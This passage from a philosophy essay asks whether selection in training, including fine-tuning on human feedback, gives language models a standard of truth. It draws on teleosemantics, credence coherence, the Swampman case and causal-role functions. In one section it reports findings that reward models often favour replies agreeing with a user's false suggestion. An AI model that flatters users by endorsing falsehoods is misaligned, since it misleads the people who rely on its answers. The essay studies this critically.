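A standard of truth has consequences that can be worked out mathematically. To measure how strongly a model believes a claim, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of answers that agree, a, with that of answers that disagree, d:

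credence in p = a / (a + d).

If a model agrees that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon with probability 0.35, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.7. Suppose that its credence in the opposite claim, measured the same way, is 0.6. The two should add up to 1. The Brier score, which is lower for credences closer to the truth, shows why this matters:

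| Credence in the claim | Credence in its opposite | Brier score if the claim is true | Brier score if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is closer to the truth in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the facts are. So if truth is the standard, the first pair is defective, and we can know this without checking what is visible from the Moon. For a pre-trained model, though, the first pair might be a good summary of text in which people assert both claims.

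### Truth or what raters believe

This argument depends largely on what fine-tuning selects for. A rater who believes the myth about the Great Wall will reward an answer that repeats it. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe, and they leave the matter open. The bacteria raise the same difficulty. Rewards favoured both states that tracked the truth and states that tracked the raters' beliefs, because the two usually agreed. When they disagree, the history of rewards does not determine which answer is the mistake.

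Sometimes the rewards do not even favour what raters believe. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models often preferred replies that agreed with a user's false suggestion. A state that such rewards strengthened might have the function of agreeing with users, and would then be working properly when it produced a falsehood. Hofweber and colleagues' conclusion that models trained on human feedback are fine-tuned for truthfulness is too general. The case for truthfulness is stronger for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where nobody's approval affects the reward.

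Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* raises a more basic objection. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, whose internal states helped them feed or flee. A language model was instead selected for adequate language, and its connection to the world comes from human raters.

The objection has some force. The theory was meant to explain how meaning arises without presupposing anyone's thoughts, but if selection depends on raters' judgements, the explanation seems to presuppose the raters' thoughts. But Coelho Mollo and Millière count a model's states as representations that depend on other representations, as a person's idea of uranium depends on what physicists have said. If evolution and learning explain what the raters' thoughts mean, the account of the model is not circular. The objection also applies less to recent robot models, because their training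 preserves some states that help the robot choose successful actions, and preserves them for that reason.

The insecure-code experiments also left open which stage of training sets the standard. Penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs used for flying, but their inability to produce flight is not a malfunction. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a function. On this view, the latest stage of a language model's training would set the standard, so truth could replace prediction. But insecure code would also be correct for a model last trained on insecure code. Hofweber and colleagues instead hold that the earlier and later stages both set standards. They point out that it is then hard to tell whether a model that contradicts itself has failed to be truthful or succeeded in learning from contradictory text.

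### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning kills Davidson as he stands near a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's matter into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. It has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On a selected-effects theory, its heart has no function, and its thoughts, if it has any, are not about anything.

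Many people find that absurd. Davidson accepted something like it, since he denied that Swampman could mean anything by its words, although his reasons concerned language learning, not biological functions. Supporters of teleosemantics can add that they are trying to discover what representation is, much as chemists discovered what water is. Our everyday ability to recognise thoughts does not make us experts on their nature, so a strong reaction to an impossible case need not count for much.

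That reply is reasonable as a defence of a theory of meaning, but it does not help the argument from selection, because a similar case can be constructed with software. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to the parameters of a fine-tuned model. The two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, so they would be equally accurate. On the historical theory, only the fine-tuned model could misrepresent the Great Wall, but someone deciding which model to consult would have no reason to prefer it.

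### Functions without a history

Another response is to define functions without reference to the past. On the causal-role view, which Robert Cummins set out in 1975, the function of a part is what it contributes to some activity of the whole system. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often use the word this way. An attention head that copies an earlier token has the function of copying if the copying contributes to the network's predictions, whether or not training selected it for that effect.

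A part has this kind of function only if it can perform it, which makes malfunction hard to explain. A pineal gland that secretes no melatonin would not be malfunctioning, because it would not have that function. Some philosophers reply that a part malfunctions when it is unusual for its type. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, most networks of one design learned the correct English rule, so the others would count as abnormal. But if most had learned the wrong rule, the few that learned the correct one would have counted as abnormal instead.

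In *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2024), Miguel García-Valdecasas and Terrence Deacon argue that past selection does not explain why a trait can work well or badly for an organism now. They look for the explanation in how organisms maintain themselves. A language model does not maintain itself, so on this view even a history of selection would not give it a standard of its own. Those who define a trait's function by past selection can reply that a present benefit may be accidental. Heart sounds help keep patients alive when doctors use them to detect disease, but making noise is not the heart's function.

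### Standards that come from users

The use of heart sounds in medicine also suggests why the normative reading fails as an argument about trust. Heart sounds are a by-product that natural selection did not refine for diagnosis, but doctors rely on them because certain sounds accompany certain faults. A diagnosis based on the sounds can be wrong even though the sounds have no standard of correctness of their own.

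People can judge a model's statements in the same way. The claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is false because of what the English words mean and how far away the Moon is. Teleosemantics is meant to explain how creatures came to have purposes at all, so it has to explain error without appealing to anyone's purposes. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer is free to use those purposes. For example, a computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designer intended that, and this was already true of the first trackpad.

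A defender of the argument from selection could insist that the standard then belongs to the user and not to the model. That may be true, and it matters to whether models have beliefs. But the argument was supposed to show that emergent behaviour deserves no trust, and a user's standard is enough to judge whether it does.

"Valid" can mean real, intended or correct, and the normative reading addresses only part of the third sense. A history of selection does not determine whether a behaviour is real or intended. It may explain why a model's internal states can be correct or incorrect in their own right, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because something can have a function without performing it. Millikan's example is sperm, which have the function of fertilising an egg although almost none do.

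Selection can favour frequent error. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may do well to see predators that are not there, since a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator can be fatal. Fine-tuning for truthfulness could give a model the function of stating facts, but the model might still repeat the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space, and testing is needed to find out how often it does.
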